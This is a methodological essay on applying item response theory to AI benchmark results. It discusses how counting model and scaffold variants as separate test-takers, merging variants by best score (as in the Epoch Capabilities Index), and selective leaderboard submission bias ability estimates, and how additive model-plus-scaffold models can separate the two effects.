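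Errors in the difficulty estimates can distort the Rasch ranking when test-takers attempt different tasks, but not when they attempt the same ones, because the ranking then depends only on total scores. If a new model takes a short test whose tasks are all rated 0.74 logits too hard, its ability estimate will also be 0.74 logits too high. Short tests are one of the main reasons to use IRT. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate scores on several benchmarks.

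### Slopes and dimensions

The two-parameter model is more vulnerable because it also estimates a slope for each item. Suppose X is a strong model, and seven of the ten other strong models pass an item, as do three of the nine weak models. With one row for X, the pass rate among strong models is 73% if X passes and 64% if it fails, both well above the 33% among weak models. With 12 rows for X, the rate is 86% if X passes and 32% if it fails, so X's result alone determines whether the item appears to separate strong models from weak ones very well or not at all.

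These slopes affect the ability estimates, because success on a steep item counts for more. If X's many rows have made the items it passes steep and the items it fails flat, the scale partly measures resemblance to X, because a model that passes the same items as X will score higher than an equally accurate model that passes others.

Related rows can also change how many abilities a benchmark seems to measure. A dozen rows that pass and fail the same odd set of tasks create a pattern that one ability can't explain, and a multidimensional psychometric model may add a separate dimension for it. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) grouped 148 AI models into 96 families by name and kept the best model in each, which lowered its estimate of the effective number of dimensions from 4.80 to 4.33. Removing related models may not explain the whole drop, since keeping only the best ones also changes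 the range of abilities in the table.

Some findings hardly depend on which models are included. *BenchScope* (2026) found that two benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank models almost identically. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven groups of models it tested, including the Qwen and Llama families taken separately. But these correlations compare total scores, where peculiarities on single questions largely average out. Slopes and difficulties are estimated for individual items, so they don't benefit from this averaging.

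### How IRT studies choose their test-takers

Published IRT studies of language models mostly compare sets of weights rather than scaffolds, but they have a milder form of the same problem because many of those sets are related. Of the 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen series. To evaluate its short tests, the study repeatedly calibrated on a random 75% of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. A random split of all 192 models puts, on average, 27 Qwen models in the calibration group and 9 in the held-out group, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the method would work for a developer whose models are all new. Two catalogue entries also appeared to serve the same weights. Rivera and colleagues caution that their item estimates come from one particular set of models and that future models will need their own calibration.

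*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) took its test-takers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that anyone could submit a model to. It dropped models below the 0.1st percentile of ability to bring the distribution closer to normal, then used 90% of the rest for calibration and 10% for testing. Filtering by ability doesn't remove related models, which often have similar abilities.

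Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning, in the results of 100 open-weight models released by March 2025 on 16 benchmarks. Ai2 notes that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. A different set of models could too, since a dimension can only show up if the models differ on it.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the results of 114 models to search for questions with wrong answer keys. They chose the models so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. This precaution matters because their method flags questions that stronger models are more likely to get "wrong". If a dozen variants of one strong model all missed a sound question, the method could flag it by mistake.

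However, the correlation between two models' answers is only a rough measure of how closely related they are, because unrelated models also tend to pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones. If every model has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 10% chance on the others, two independent models will correlate at 0.64. A cut-off of 0.8 removes near-duplicates but can still keep models that share many quirks.

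Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard. Many were fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. They warn that this overlap inflates precision and biases the results towards the dominant families. They kept all the submissions but added an effect for each contributor, so that submissions from the same contributor no longer counted as unrelated. Contributors accounted for 8.6% of the variance in scores, about twice as much as model architecture. After all the adjustments, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth. The adjustments also changed which ability was being ranked, so relatedness explains only part of the change in rankings. Grouping by contributor is also imperfect, because hundreds of contributors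 can fine-tune the same original model.

### Simulations and warnings about pseudoreplication

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well IRT software handles AI data. They took realistic item properties and ability distributions from six benchmarks, simulated results under three IRT models, and tried to recover the true values with four estimation methods, across 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

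Entering variants as rows can easily produce such a distribution, with a clump of similar abilities for each base model. It also makes a small set of models look larger than it is. Shared peculiarities are a separate problem from clumped abilities. Standard IRT models assume local independence, so simulations based on them leave out the term u. The errors from shared peculiarities would add to those Jiang and colleagues found.

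Experimental scientists call the underlying mistake *pseudoreplication*, which means treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from independent units. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, explains that the right unit depends on the question. The unit is the model in a comparison of several models, but it is the prompt in a study of how prompts affect one model, as in PromptEval.

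Counting variants separately does most harm when an analyst uses the estimated abilities to draw conclusions about models in general, for example that closed models are better than open ones. Sixty rows then look like strong evidence, even though they come from only 20 models. Methods that account for clustering only partly fix this, because they need many clusters (here, models). *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 and reports that, with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Lin suggests at least 20 models for a multilevel analysis but doubts that any single threshold fits all cases. With fewer than five, Lin advises describing the tested models without generalising beyond them.

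*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that even separate language models are not mutually independent systems. Counting each set of weights once removes the most closely related test-takers, but models from the same developer, or trained on similar data, may still share some gaps in capability.

### The case for separate rows

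Separate rows are still often worth keeping. Someone choosing a coding agent needs an ability estimate for each system, which a single row per base model can't provide. If every model has run under the same scaffolds, no model gets extra weight, and the main damage is to the standard errors. Small, uneven numbers of variants per model can also be harmless, as in Mallinson's survey, where nobody had more than five records.

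A small amount of duplication may not matter much, even when it is uneven. Keough's data included 433 surplus responses from repeated runs, and 87 combinations of model, prompt and instructions appeared five times each. Reducing every combination to one response changed the recomputed average scores by at most 0.03 on a five-point scale. However, the surplus was only 5% of the data, compared with 39% in the example of model X.

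Related models can differ on many items without being independent test-takers. Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-item ability test could not tell apart, 24 of them from the same developer. The pairs still gave different results on a median of 1,052 of about 5,000 items, and no pair in the study differed on fewer than 284. But two unrelated models that each had an 80% chance of getting any item right would differ on 32% of items, more than the median of 21% for these pairs. The paired models also had different weights or sizes, and variants of one model should be more alike.

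The strength of the case against counting variants separately depends on what the analyst wants to generalise to. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that whether researchers need to adjust for clusters depends on how they sampled the data or assigned treatments, and that correlation within clusters alone does not require it. If the analyst only wants to describe the 60 systems in a table, there is no wider population of models to misjudge. If the analyst wants to estimate difficulties that will hold for next year's models, they have in effect sampled 20 models and tested each three times, so the base model should be the unit of analysis.

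### Weighting, resampling and held-out models

An analyst can keep all the rows and reduce their influence by weighting them. An ordinary fit weights every row equally in the log-likelihood, the quantity that the software maximises. Multiplying each row's contribution by 1/m, where m is the number of variants of its base model, gives every base model a total weight of one. In the example of model X, each of the 12 variants gets a weight of 1/12, and the pass rate returns to 50%.

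Giving every model equal weight is slightly too strict if variants carry some information of their own. Weighting each row by 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) allows for this. X's 12 rows would count as 1.2 models at ρ = 0.8 and as 3.75 at ρ = 0.2. The analyst can then fix the item difficulties at their weighted estimates and score each variant against them. A more ambitious alternative is to use partial pooling to estimate the relationship between variants within the psychometric model.

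Weighting fixes the difficulties but not their standard errors. For those, the analyst can use a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole base models:

1. Draw 20 base models at random from the 20 in the table, allowing repeats.
2. Include all the variants of each model drawn, and include them twice if the model comes up twice.
3. Refit the IRT model and record the difficulties.
4. Repeat many times and use the spread of each difficulty as its standard error.

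X will be missing from about 36% of these samples, so an item difficulty estimate that depends heavily on X will vary widely between them. Resampling individual rows would hide the problem, because X would make up roughly 39% of almost every sample. Lin recommends the cluster bootstrap as a check on other methods but warns that it does not make up for having too few models.

Counting variants separately can also make predictions look more accurate than they would be for a new model. Suppose the analyst sets aside a random quarter of the 60 rows and predicts them from the other 45. About 95% of the rows set aside will have at least one other variant of the same base model among the 45, and the estimated item difficulties will already reflect that variant's peculiarities. Holding out whole base models, with all their variants, avoids this. Holding out whole families is a stricter test, and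 a fairer one if the aim is to predict the results of a new developer's models. If the aim is to predict how known models will do under a new scaffold, the analyst should hold out scaffolds and keep the models' other variants in the calibration data.

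## What goes wrong when all variants are merged into one score?

Merging a model's variants into one row solves the weighting problem, since no base model can then count twelve times, but the analyst still has to choose the row's score. The usual choices are the model's best score, its average score and its score under one standard scaffold, and they estimate different things.

### What each rule estimates

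Let μₛ be the success rate a base model would have under scaffold s over unlimited repeated tests on tasks of the same kind. The best-score rule is meant to estimate the largest μₛ among the scaffolds tried, and the average is meant to estimate their mean. Testing every model with one standard scaffold, chosen in advance, estimates μₛ for that scaffold only.

In the first invented example, model X scores 50%, 60% and 70% under scaffolds A, B and C, and model Y scores 62% in its only run. X leads Y on its best score (70%) but trails on its average (60%). If Y's run used scaffold B, the two models score 60% and 62% under that scaffold. Only this comparison gives both models the same software and the same number of tries.

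An average over scaffolds depends on which ones people happened to try. Adding a bare scaffold to X's list would lower its average without any change in X. The average has a clear meaning only if the scaffolds represent something, such as the products customers use, weighted by how much they use them. Averaging over reruns, by contrast, reduces noise without changing the quantity being estimated, because the runs all estimate the same μ. *MLE-bench*, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering, recommends at least three runs with different random seeds, reported as a mean with its standard error.

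A standard scaffold is the easiest rule to interpret, but it favours models that suit it. In CAIS's tests, GPT-5.4 nano scored far behind GPT-5.4 under Terminus 2 but almost level with it under Codex. Standard scaffolds also change over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple loop in which the model takes one action, sees the output and gets a reminder of its remaining token budget. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the software environments and the token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It re-evaluated key models and now leaves the older results out of its default chart. Combining the old and new scores would mean comparing results from two different set-ups under the same name.

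### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-score rule has its most prominent use in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

This is the two-parameter IRT model with whole benchmarks in place of single items. C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b and α_b are the difficulty and slope of benchmark b. Each cell of the table holds a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or a fail. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.

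A benchmark's slope determines how much a change in its score affects a model's ECI. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Near a score of 50%, one ECI point therefore corresponds to about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. If all of a model's scores were 5 points too high, its ECI would be too high by about 1 point if its benchmarks were all like ARC-AGI and 2.5 points if they were all like WeirdML.

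Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports ECI scores for 264 models. When a model has several results on a benchmark, ECI uses the highest across evaluation settings to capture the upper end of the model's capabilities. It merges results only for models with the same name and release date, so versions of GPT-4o with different release dates remain separate test-takers.

An earlier ECI table scored each setting separately, which shows how much the merging hides. In that table, Epoch AI put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 138.07 without extended thinking and at 142.50 with a thinking budget of 32,000 tokens, a gap of 4.4 points. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. The time horizon measures how long a task AI agents can complete.

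Scoring variants separately also caused problems. GPT-5 scored 149.63 at high effort and 150.00 at medium, although it did better at high effort on both mathematics benchmarks in the table. This is probably because the two settings had results on different sets of other benchmarks. Merging combines these incomplete results, which also helps more models reach the minimum of four benchmark scores.

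Merged scores seem to be higher than those of separate variants. In Epoch AI's table with one score per model, o3 scores 147.06, compared with 144.14 and 144.25 for its medium and high settings in the earlier table. o1 scores 142.67, compared with 140.83 and 140.65. Taking the higher score on each benchmark should raise the merged score, but the benchmark data may also have changed between the two tables, so the differences don't measure the effect of merging.

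### Does the rule cover scaffolds?

Epoch AI's examples of settings are thinking effort and inference provider (the company whose servers run the model), not scaffolds. For at least one benchmark in the index, Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, the best scaffold probably determines the score. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* states that its leaderboard and model pages list only the best-performing agent-model pairing for each model version, while its chart shows every submitted run. SWE-bench Verified also feeds the index, and Epoch AI's results on it have included runs under Claude Code and Codex since February 2026.

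*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, took a narrower approach. It fitted the same formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It left out the many agent scaffolds that people had built for SWE-bench Verified because a model under a special scaffold rarely has results on several benchmarks, so it does little to connect them, and because a system tuned for one benchmark could get an unrepresentative capability estimate.

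A row in Ho and colleagues' table of capabilities can mix scores from different configurations, even though names such as "o3-high" and "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking)" suggest a single one. Where a model had results under several evaluation settings, they took the maximum. They also drew many scores from external sources, which generally don't use the same scaffold for every model on a benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, some scaffolds set or adjust the reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator can't correct, so a row labelled "high" may contain a score obtained at a different effort.

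Using different scaffolds for different benchmarks does no harm if all models use the same scaffold on each benchmark. If all models attempt Terminal-Bench under one scaffold and SWE-bench under another, each scaffold's general effect becomes part of the benchmark's estimated difficulty D_b, much as in racking. A problem arises when models attempt the same benchmark under different scaffolds, because the scaffolds' effect can then enter the formula only as a difference in the models' capability or as noise. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, scaffold and computing time, and that their capability estimates may therefore not fully represent general capability.

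### Records that no system achieved

Taking the best score separately on each benchmark can produce a record that belongs to no system. Suppose a model runs under two scaffolds on two benchmarks:

| Run | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold A | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Scaffold B | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Merged record | 70% | 60% | 65% |

No system that was actually run earned the merged record's scores of 70% and 60%. A rival model that scores 62% on both benchmarks under a single scaffold is better on average than either real system, but it ranks below the merged record, which averages 65%. A buyer who relied on that ranking would install scaffold A or B and get a system that averages 55%.

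The merged record also hides each scaffold's weaknesses. This matters more in an index that covers several abilities. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent rebuild of the Epoch index, estimates agentic capabilities separately from scientific knowledge. A model that looks strong on both axes could owe those results to two different set-ups, each strong on only one.

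The merged record is easier to defend as a claim about the weights. The model solved 70% of one benchmark and 60% of the other, using a different scaffold for each, and a user who knows which kind of task is coming could switch between the scaffolds. The record becomes misleading when readers take it as the performance of one product.

In Epoch AI's earlier table, o4-mini scored 19% at medium effort and 17% at high effort on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Its score of 82% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition came from high effort. The best-score rule would therefore combine a medium-effort 19% with a high-effort 82%. The two-point difference on FrontierMath is small, and if it arose by chance, 19% slightly overstates what either setting can do.

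The problem is worse for analysts who use single items. If they count a task as solved whenever any variant solved it, the merged row can beat every variant even when all the variants are equally good at every task. For example, if two runs of an identical setup each solve 60% of tasks and disagree on 13% of them, each run solved half of the disputed tasks, so together they solved 60 + 6.5 = 66.5%. Choosing one variant's entire row avoids this, as does recording the number of successes out of total attempts.

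### Why the best of several scores is too high

Even on a single benchmark, the best-score rule tends to overestimate the best variant's expected score. Each observed score is the variant's expected score μₛ plus a chance error eₛ that averages zero. The highest observed score tends to come from a variant that was good, lucky or both, so on average it exceeds the largest μₛ.

The bias is easiest to calculate when the scaffolds are equally good. Suppose each has a true success rate of 60% and attempts 50 tasks. If the results are independent, the standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 percentage points. The highest of three normally distributed scores is on average 0.85 standard errors above the true rate, and the highest of eight is 1.42 above it. The best of three scores will therefore average about 6 points too high, and the best of eight about 10. With 500 tasks, these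 biases fall to about 2 and 3 points.

These are upper limits because all the variants attempt the same tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain easy tasks, every variant gains and none gets ahead of the others, so only the luck that differs between variants contributes to the bias. Two independent runs at 60% would disagree on 48% of tasks, but Liu and Han measured a flip rate of only 13%. With that flip rate, the relevant standard error is √(0.13/(2 × 50)), or 3.6 points. The table gives the bias in percentage points under both assumptions.

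| Variants tried | 50 tasks, independent | 50 tasks, 13% flips | 500 tasks, independent | 500 tasks, 13% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

The bias is largest when the scaffolds perform about equally well. If one of two scaffolds is truly 10 points better, then with 50 tasks and the 13% flip rate it will nearly always score higher, and its score will be too high by less than 0.1 points on average.

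Unlike ordinary noise, this bias doesn't average out over many benchmarks. Suppose a model has eight equally good variants and takes ten benchmarks of 50 tasks each. If an analyst picks the best variant separately for each benchmark, every score is about 5 points too high, and so is the average. Picking the one variant with the best average makes that average only 1.6 points too high, the same as on a single benchmark of 500 tasks. An analyst who wants the best score can therefore avoid most of the bias, as well as composite records, by choosing one variant for the entire record.

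The bias would largely cancel in a ranking if every model had the same number of equally noisy tries, but popular models get more tries. The ECI doesn't correct for this, because Epoch AI estimates one noise level for each benchmark, regardless of who ran the test or how often. The best score from a dozen submissions is therefore treated like the score of a single run, and the interval around the model's ECI doesn't reflect the selection. If developers also try more variants of newer models, the bias can distort trends over time.

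### Selective submission to a leaderboard

Developers can add to the bias by testing privately and publishing only the good results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one model beats another depends on the difference between their ratings. Bradley-Terry has the same form as the Rasch model, with an opponent in place of an item.

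Singh and colleagues found that some developers could test many models privately and choose which one to publish. They counted 27 private models from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories. These models probably had different weights, unlike scaffold variants, but publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result in both cases.

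To show the effect of chance, they submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. One pair is too few to estimate the typical size of the effect. If those margins are 95% intervals, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would be rated about 20 points too high on average.

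They also submitted two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. These were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Part of that gap may be a real difference in quality. Choosing a version that users truly prefer is ordinary product development, and its rating then describes it fairly, provided that the developer releases it. Singh and colleagues point out that the version on the leaderboard didn't have to match the one available to customers.

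In their simulations, a developer whose models are weaker on average can overtake a stronger rival that submits only once by submitting several variants. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, so the simulations are better evidence that submitting more variants raises the score than of how much it does. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

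The recommendations include publishing every result, with no option to withdraw it, and setting a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time per developer. The limit alone would help less than it appears to, because the best of three equally good entries still scores about 0.85 standard errors above the truth, compared with about 2 for the best of 27. Publishing every result does more, because readers can then see how many variants were tried and how much their scores differed.

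Epoch AI accepts that developers may report only their most flattering results, so it adds its own evaluations and those of independent leaderboards, which appear regardless of outcome. This reduces selection by developers, but taking the highest score for the index is still a form of selection, and teams can still withhold weak runs from leaderboards that rely on submissions, such as Terminal-Bench.

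### When the best score is the right one

There is still a strong case for using the best score to measure what a model could do. A low score under one scaffold may reflect a broken connection to the benchmark or a reply cut short, whereas a high score, if nobody leaked the answers, shows that the model can solve the tasks. Averaging the two would lower the model's score because of a faulty test. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find security flaws should care little that it failed under two poor scaffolds if it succeeded under a third.

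Repeated runs can't replace a search for better settings. In 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings. The 16 runs made its estimate precise for its own settings, but they don't show how the model would do under Anthropic's.

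Averaging repeated runs reduces the bias that comes from reporting only the best variant's score. With 16 runs of each variant, the chance error shrinks by a factor of four, and the bias for eight variants on 50 tasks falls from about 5 points to 1.3. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and its mock AIME, so picking the best effort setting should inflate those scores only slightly. The risk of inflation is greater for expensive agent benchmarks, where a score often comes from one or a few runs.

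### Choosing on one set of tasks and scoring on another

The International Network advises tuning on one set of items and reporting on another to avoid overfitting. This also removes the bias from reporting the best variant's score. With 500 tasks, an evaluator could run all eight variants on 100 of them, pick the highest scorer and report only its score on the other 400. Luck on the first 100 tasks can't raise the score on the rest, so the estimate is unbiased for the chosen variant.

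The drawback is a less reliable choice. If one of two scaffolds is truly 3 points better, an evaluator using 100 tasks will pick it about 80% of the time at the 13% flip rate, compared with 97% using all 500. A wrong choice lowers the score by 3 points, so the reported score falls short of the true best by 0.6 points on average. To use every task for measurement, the evaluator can split the benchmark in half, choose a scaffold on each half, score each choice on the other half and average the two results.

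When a benchmark is too small to split, the evaluator can pick the variant that scored best in the first runs, run it again on the same tasks and publish only the second result. The published score then no longer includes the luck of the first run, but it can still be inflated by prompts tuned to those tasks.

Published results often don't allow any of this, because the variant to report has already been chosen. A report can still state how many variants were tried, including the discarded ones, and give the spread. A buyer learns much more from "70%, the best of three scaffolds that averaged 60%" than from "70%". Leaderboards can list variants side by side, as Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* does with effort settings. Its top two entries are Claude Fable 5.1 at max and extra-high effort, with 91.4% and 91.0%, so readers can see that the choice between them hardly affects the score.

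An analyst who has every variant's score can also compare models as if each had had the same number of tries. If one model has more variants than its rival, the analyst takes every subset of its scores with as many scores as the rival has variants, then averages the best score from each subset. X's three scores of 50%, 60% and 70% form three pairs, whose best scores are 60%, 70% and 70%, so X's expected best of two is 66.7%. Y had only one try, so the fair figure for X in that comparison is its average, 60%. This method treats the variants as interchangeable tries, which is wrong if one model's scaffolds were carefully built and the other's were not.

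Outsiders can test how much the merging rule matters for the ECI. Epoch AI's *Overview* links to the index's public code, so anyone with the unmerged scores can refit the index using one variant per model, or averages instead of maxima, to see which models change rank.

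## Can one statistical model separate the model's ability from the scaffold's contribution?

Giving every variant its own row counts a base model several times, and merging the rows hides how much of a score came from the scaffold. An analyst can avoid both problems by estimating one ability for each base model and one effect for each scaffold. This works if enough models have run in the same scaffolds. The estimated scaffold effect is an average, so it can be badly wrong for a particular model.

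### The additive model

In the Rasch model, the log-odds that agent i solves task j are θᵢ − βⱼ, and each agent has its own ability θᵢ. But an agent is a pair, base model m in scaffold s. Ge and colleagues therefore replace θᵢ with the sum θₘ + θₛ, which gives

P(success) = σ(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ)

Here θₘ is the base model's ability and θₛ is the scaffold's contribution, which is the same number of logits for every model and every task. If θₘ is 0.8, θₛ is −0.3 and βⱼ is 0.5, the log-odds of success are 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0, which is a 50% chance. In a scaffold with a contribution of +0.5, the same model would have a 69% chance of solving the same task. For 20 models in three scaffolds, giving each combination its own row requires estimating 60 abilities, while the additive model requires 20 abilities and three contributions.

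Psychometricians use the same form when examiners differ in strictness. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which studies ratings of written summaries, models the log-odds of a rating one step higher as the summary's quality, minus the rater's severity, minus terms for the aspect rated and the step on the rating scale. A scaffold's contribution takes the place of the rater's severity, but is added instead of subtracted. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted models of this kind to nine language models' ratings of hate speech and found that the language models differed from human raters on particular items as well as in overall severity. A single number per rater can't capture differences on particular items, so a single number per scaffold would miss any similar differences between scaffolds.

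### Logits and percentage points

A fixed contribution in logits adds a different number of percentage points depending on the model's success rate without the scaffold. The table shows how much a scaffold that contributes 0.5 logits adds on a single task.

| Success without the scaffold | Success with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 3 |
| 50% | 62% | 12 |
| 80% | 87% | 7 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 |

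Gaps in percentage points are not comparable across score levels, because a rise from 50% to 55% equals 0.20 logits and a rise from 90% to 95% equals 0.75.

The scaffold's effect on the benchmark score also depends on the spread of task difficulties. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, the scaffold raises its score by 12 points. If it has a 5% chance on half the tasks and a 95% chance on the other half, its score also starts at 50%, but the same scaffold adds only 2.5 points.

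*Beyond the Model* (2026) found that elaborate scaffolds gain less over mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified as the base model gets stronger. Some of that decline would appear even if every scaffold added the same number of logits to every model, because stronger models have fewer tasks left to gain. But the difference between points and logits can't explain the paper's results for DeepSeek models. OpenCode brought little improvement for DeepSeek-R1 and more for V3 and V3.1, yet with V4-Pro it scored 34.3 against 33.7 for mini-SWE-agent. From 33.7, a scaffold that added 0.5 logits would raise the score by about 12 points.

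### Predicting results for untested pairs

Ge and colleagues fitted the additive model to public results from four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, which tests software optimisation. Only SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench have results from several scaffolds. On the other two, every model ran in the same scaffold, so those results can't be used to test whether model ability and scaffold contribution are additive.

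The researchers first hid a random fifth of the individual results and predicted them from the rest. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The additive model's AUC was within 0.001 of ordinary IRT's on both benchmarks that had several scaffolds, although ordinary IRT gives every model-scaffold pair its own ability.

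They then held out whole pairs of base model and scaffold, choosing only pairs whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data. Ordinary IRT can't predict results for these pairs, because it has no ability estimate for an agent missing from the training data.

| Prediction method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
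| Additive model | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Ordinary IRT fitted to all results, including the hidden ones | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The additive model closes at least 80% of the gap between the simple average and a model fitted with the answers included. That is a good result for rough forecasts of new combinations, but it is weaker evidence that scaffold contributions are real and constant. This is because much of the AUC comes from differences in task difficulty, as the first row shows, and the comparison doesn't include a model with base-model abilities but no scaffold term.

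Their test of other formulas also suggests that a high AUC is weak evidence about how model and scaffold abilities combine, because formulas with opposite assumptions predicted results almost equally well. On hidden individual results from SWE-bench Verified, the sum of θₘ and θₛ had an AUC of 0.939. Replacing the sum with the larger of the two, which assumes that a good scaffold can make up for a weak model, gave 0.937. Using the smaller, which assumes that the weaker part limits the whole agent, also gave 0.937.

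For 30 unseen model-scaffold pairs on SWE-bench Verified, the additive forecast of ability was off by an average of 0.79 logits, the difference between a 50% and a 69% chance of success. That is more than the estimated contribution of most scaffolds in the study. The forecast is still a useful starting point for a short adaptive test, since matching its accuracy took results from about ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, starting from the forecast no longer made a difference.

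### The fixed-scaffold check

Terminal-Bench allows a check on θₘ because its creators ran all their models in one scaffold, Terminus 2. Ge and colleagues fitted ordinary IRT to those runs alone. The resulting abilities correlated at 0.974 with the θₘ values from the additive fit to all the benchmark's results.

They take the match as support for interpreting θₘ as the base model's own ability, but the test is weak. The data contain 38 base models in 112 pairs, so the average model ran in Terminus 2 and about two other scaffolds. They note that this small number may be why the additive formula hardly restricts the fit, which would help explain the very high correlation. Both datasets also include the Terminus 2 runs, which raises the correlation. A high correlation can also coexist with sizeable errors when models differ widely in ability. If the abilities have a standard deviation of 2 logits,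 a correlation of 0.974 still leaves a typical discrepancy of about 0.45 logits, almost as large as the scaffold effect in the table above.

### Shared scaffolds and identification

Suppose that every developer tests its model only in its own scaffold. Model X runs in scaffold A with a combined ability of 1.0, and model Y runs in scaffold B with 0.4. X may be the better model and the scaffolds equal, or X may have an ability of only 0.2 and scaffold A contribute 0.8, while Y has 0.4 and scaffold B contributes nothing. The data can't distinguish these cases, because adding any constant to the model's ability θₘ and subtracting it from the scaffold's contribution θₛ leaves their sum unchanged, and the predictions depend only on the sum. Statisticians call such parameters *unidentified*. More tasks and reruns make the estimated sums more precise but don't help divide them between model and scaffold.

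One more run can separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. If X also runs in scaffold B and reaches 0.6, then A adds 0.4 more than B, because the same model ran in both. X is 0.2 better than Y, because both ran in B. The additive model can then predict 0.8 for the missing pair, Y in A.

A graph can show whether a larger dataset allows such comparisons. It has a dot for each model and each scaffold, and a line joins each model to every scaffold it was tested with. If the lines connect all the dots, the data determine the difference between any two models or any two scaffolds. If the graph splits into separate pieces, comparisons between the pieces are arbitrary. Terminal-Bench's graph is connected through Terminus 2. When a benchmark uses only one scaffold, its results can't separate the scaffold's contribution from the average difficulty of the tasks. Separating them requires results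 from another benchmark where that scaffold ran alongside others.

Fitting software may print a full set of numbers even when the data don't determine them. Bayesian fits like that of Ge and colleagues start from a *prior*, an assumption about which values are plausible. Where the data can't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, the split depends on the prior. In their four-benchmark fit, 46 of the 72 scaffolds occur only once. They warn that many of these values are poorly calibrated, and that a scaffold seen once with a strong model tends to get a high value. The top of that list is therefore not a reliable ranking of scaffolds for a buyer.

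A connected dataset is also not enough to test additivity. In the example, three pairs are just enough to determine all the parameters, so the additive model fits them perfectly whether or not it is true. The fourth pair provides the first check, because if Y in A reaches 0.3 instead of the predicted 0.8, the contributions aren't additive. In general, estimating the parameters for M models and S scaffolds in a connected dataset takes M + S − 1 pairs, and only additional pairs test the formula. A scaffold that occurs once adds one pair and one unknown, so it doesn't help test additivity.

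The result can also depend on which model-scaffold pairs connect the models. In CAIS's runs, GPT-5.4 was well ahead of GPT-5.4 nano in Terminus 2 but nearly level with it in Codex. An analyst who can connect the two models only through Terminus 2 will conclude that nano is much weaker, and the fit will show no sign of a problem.

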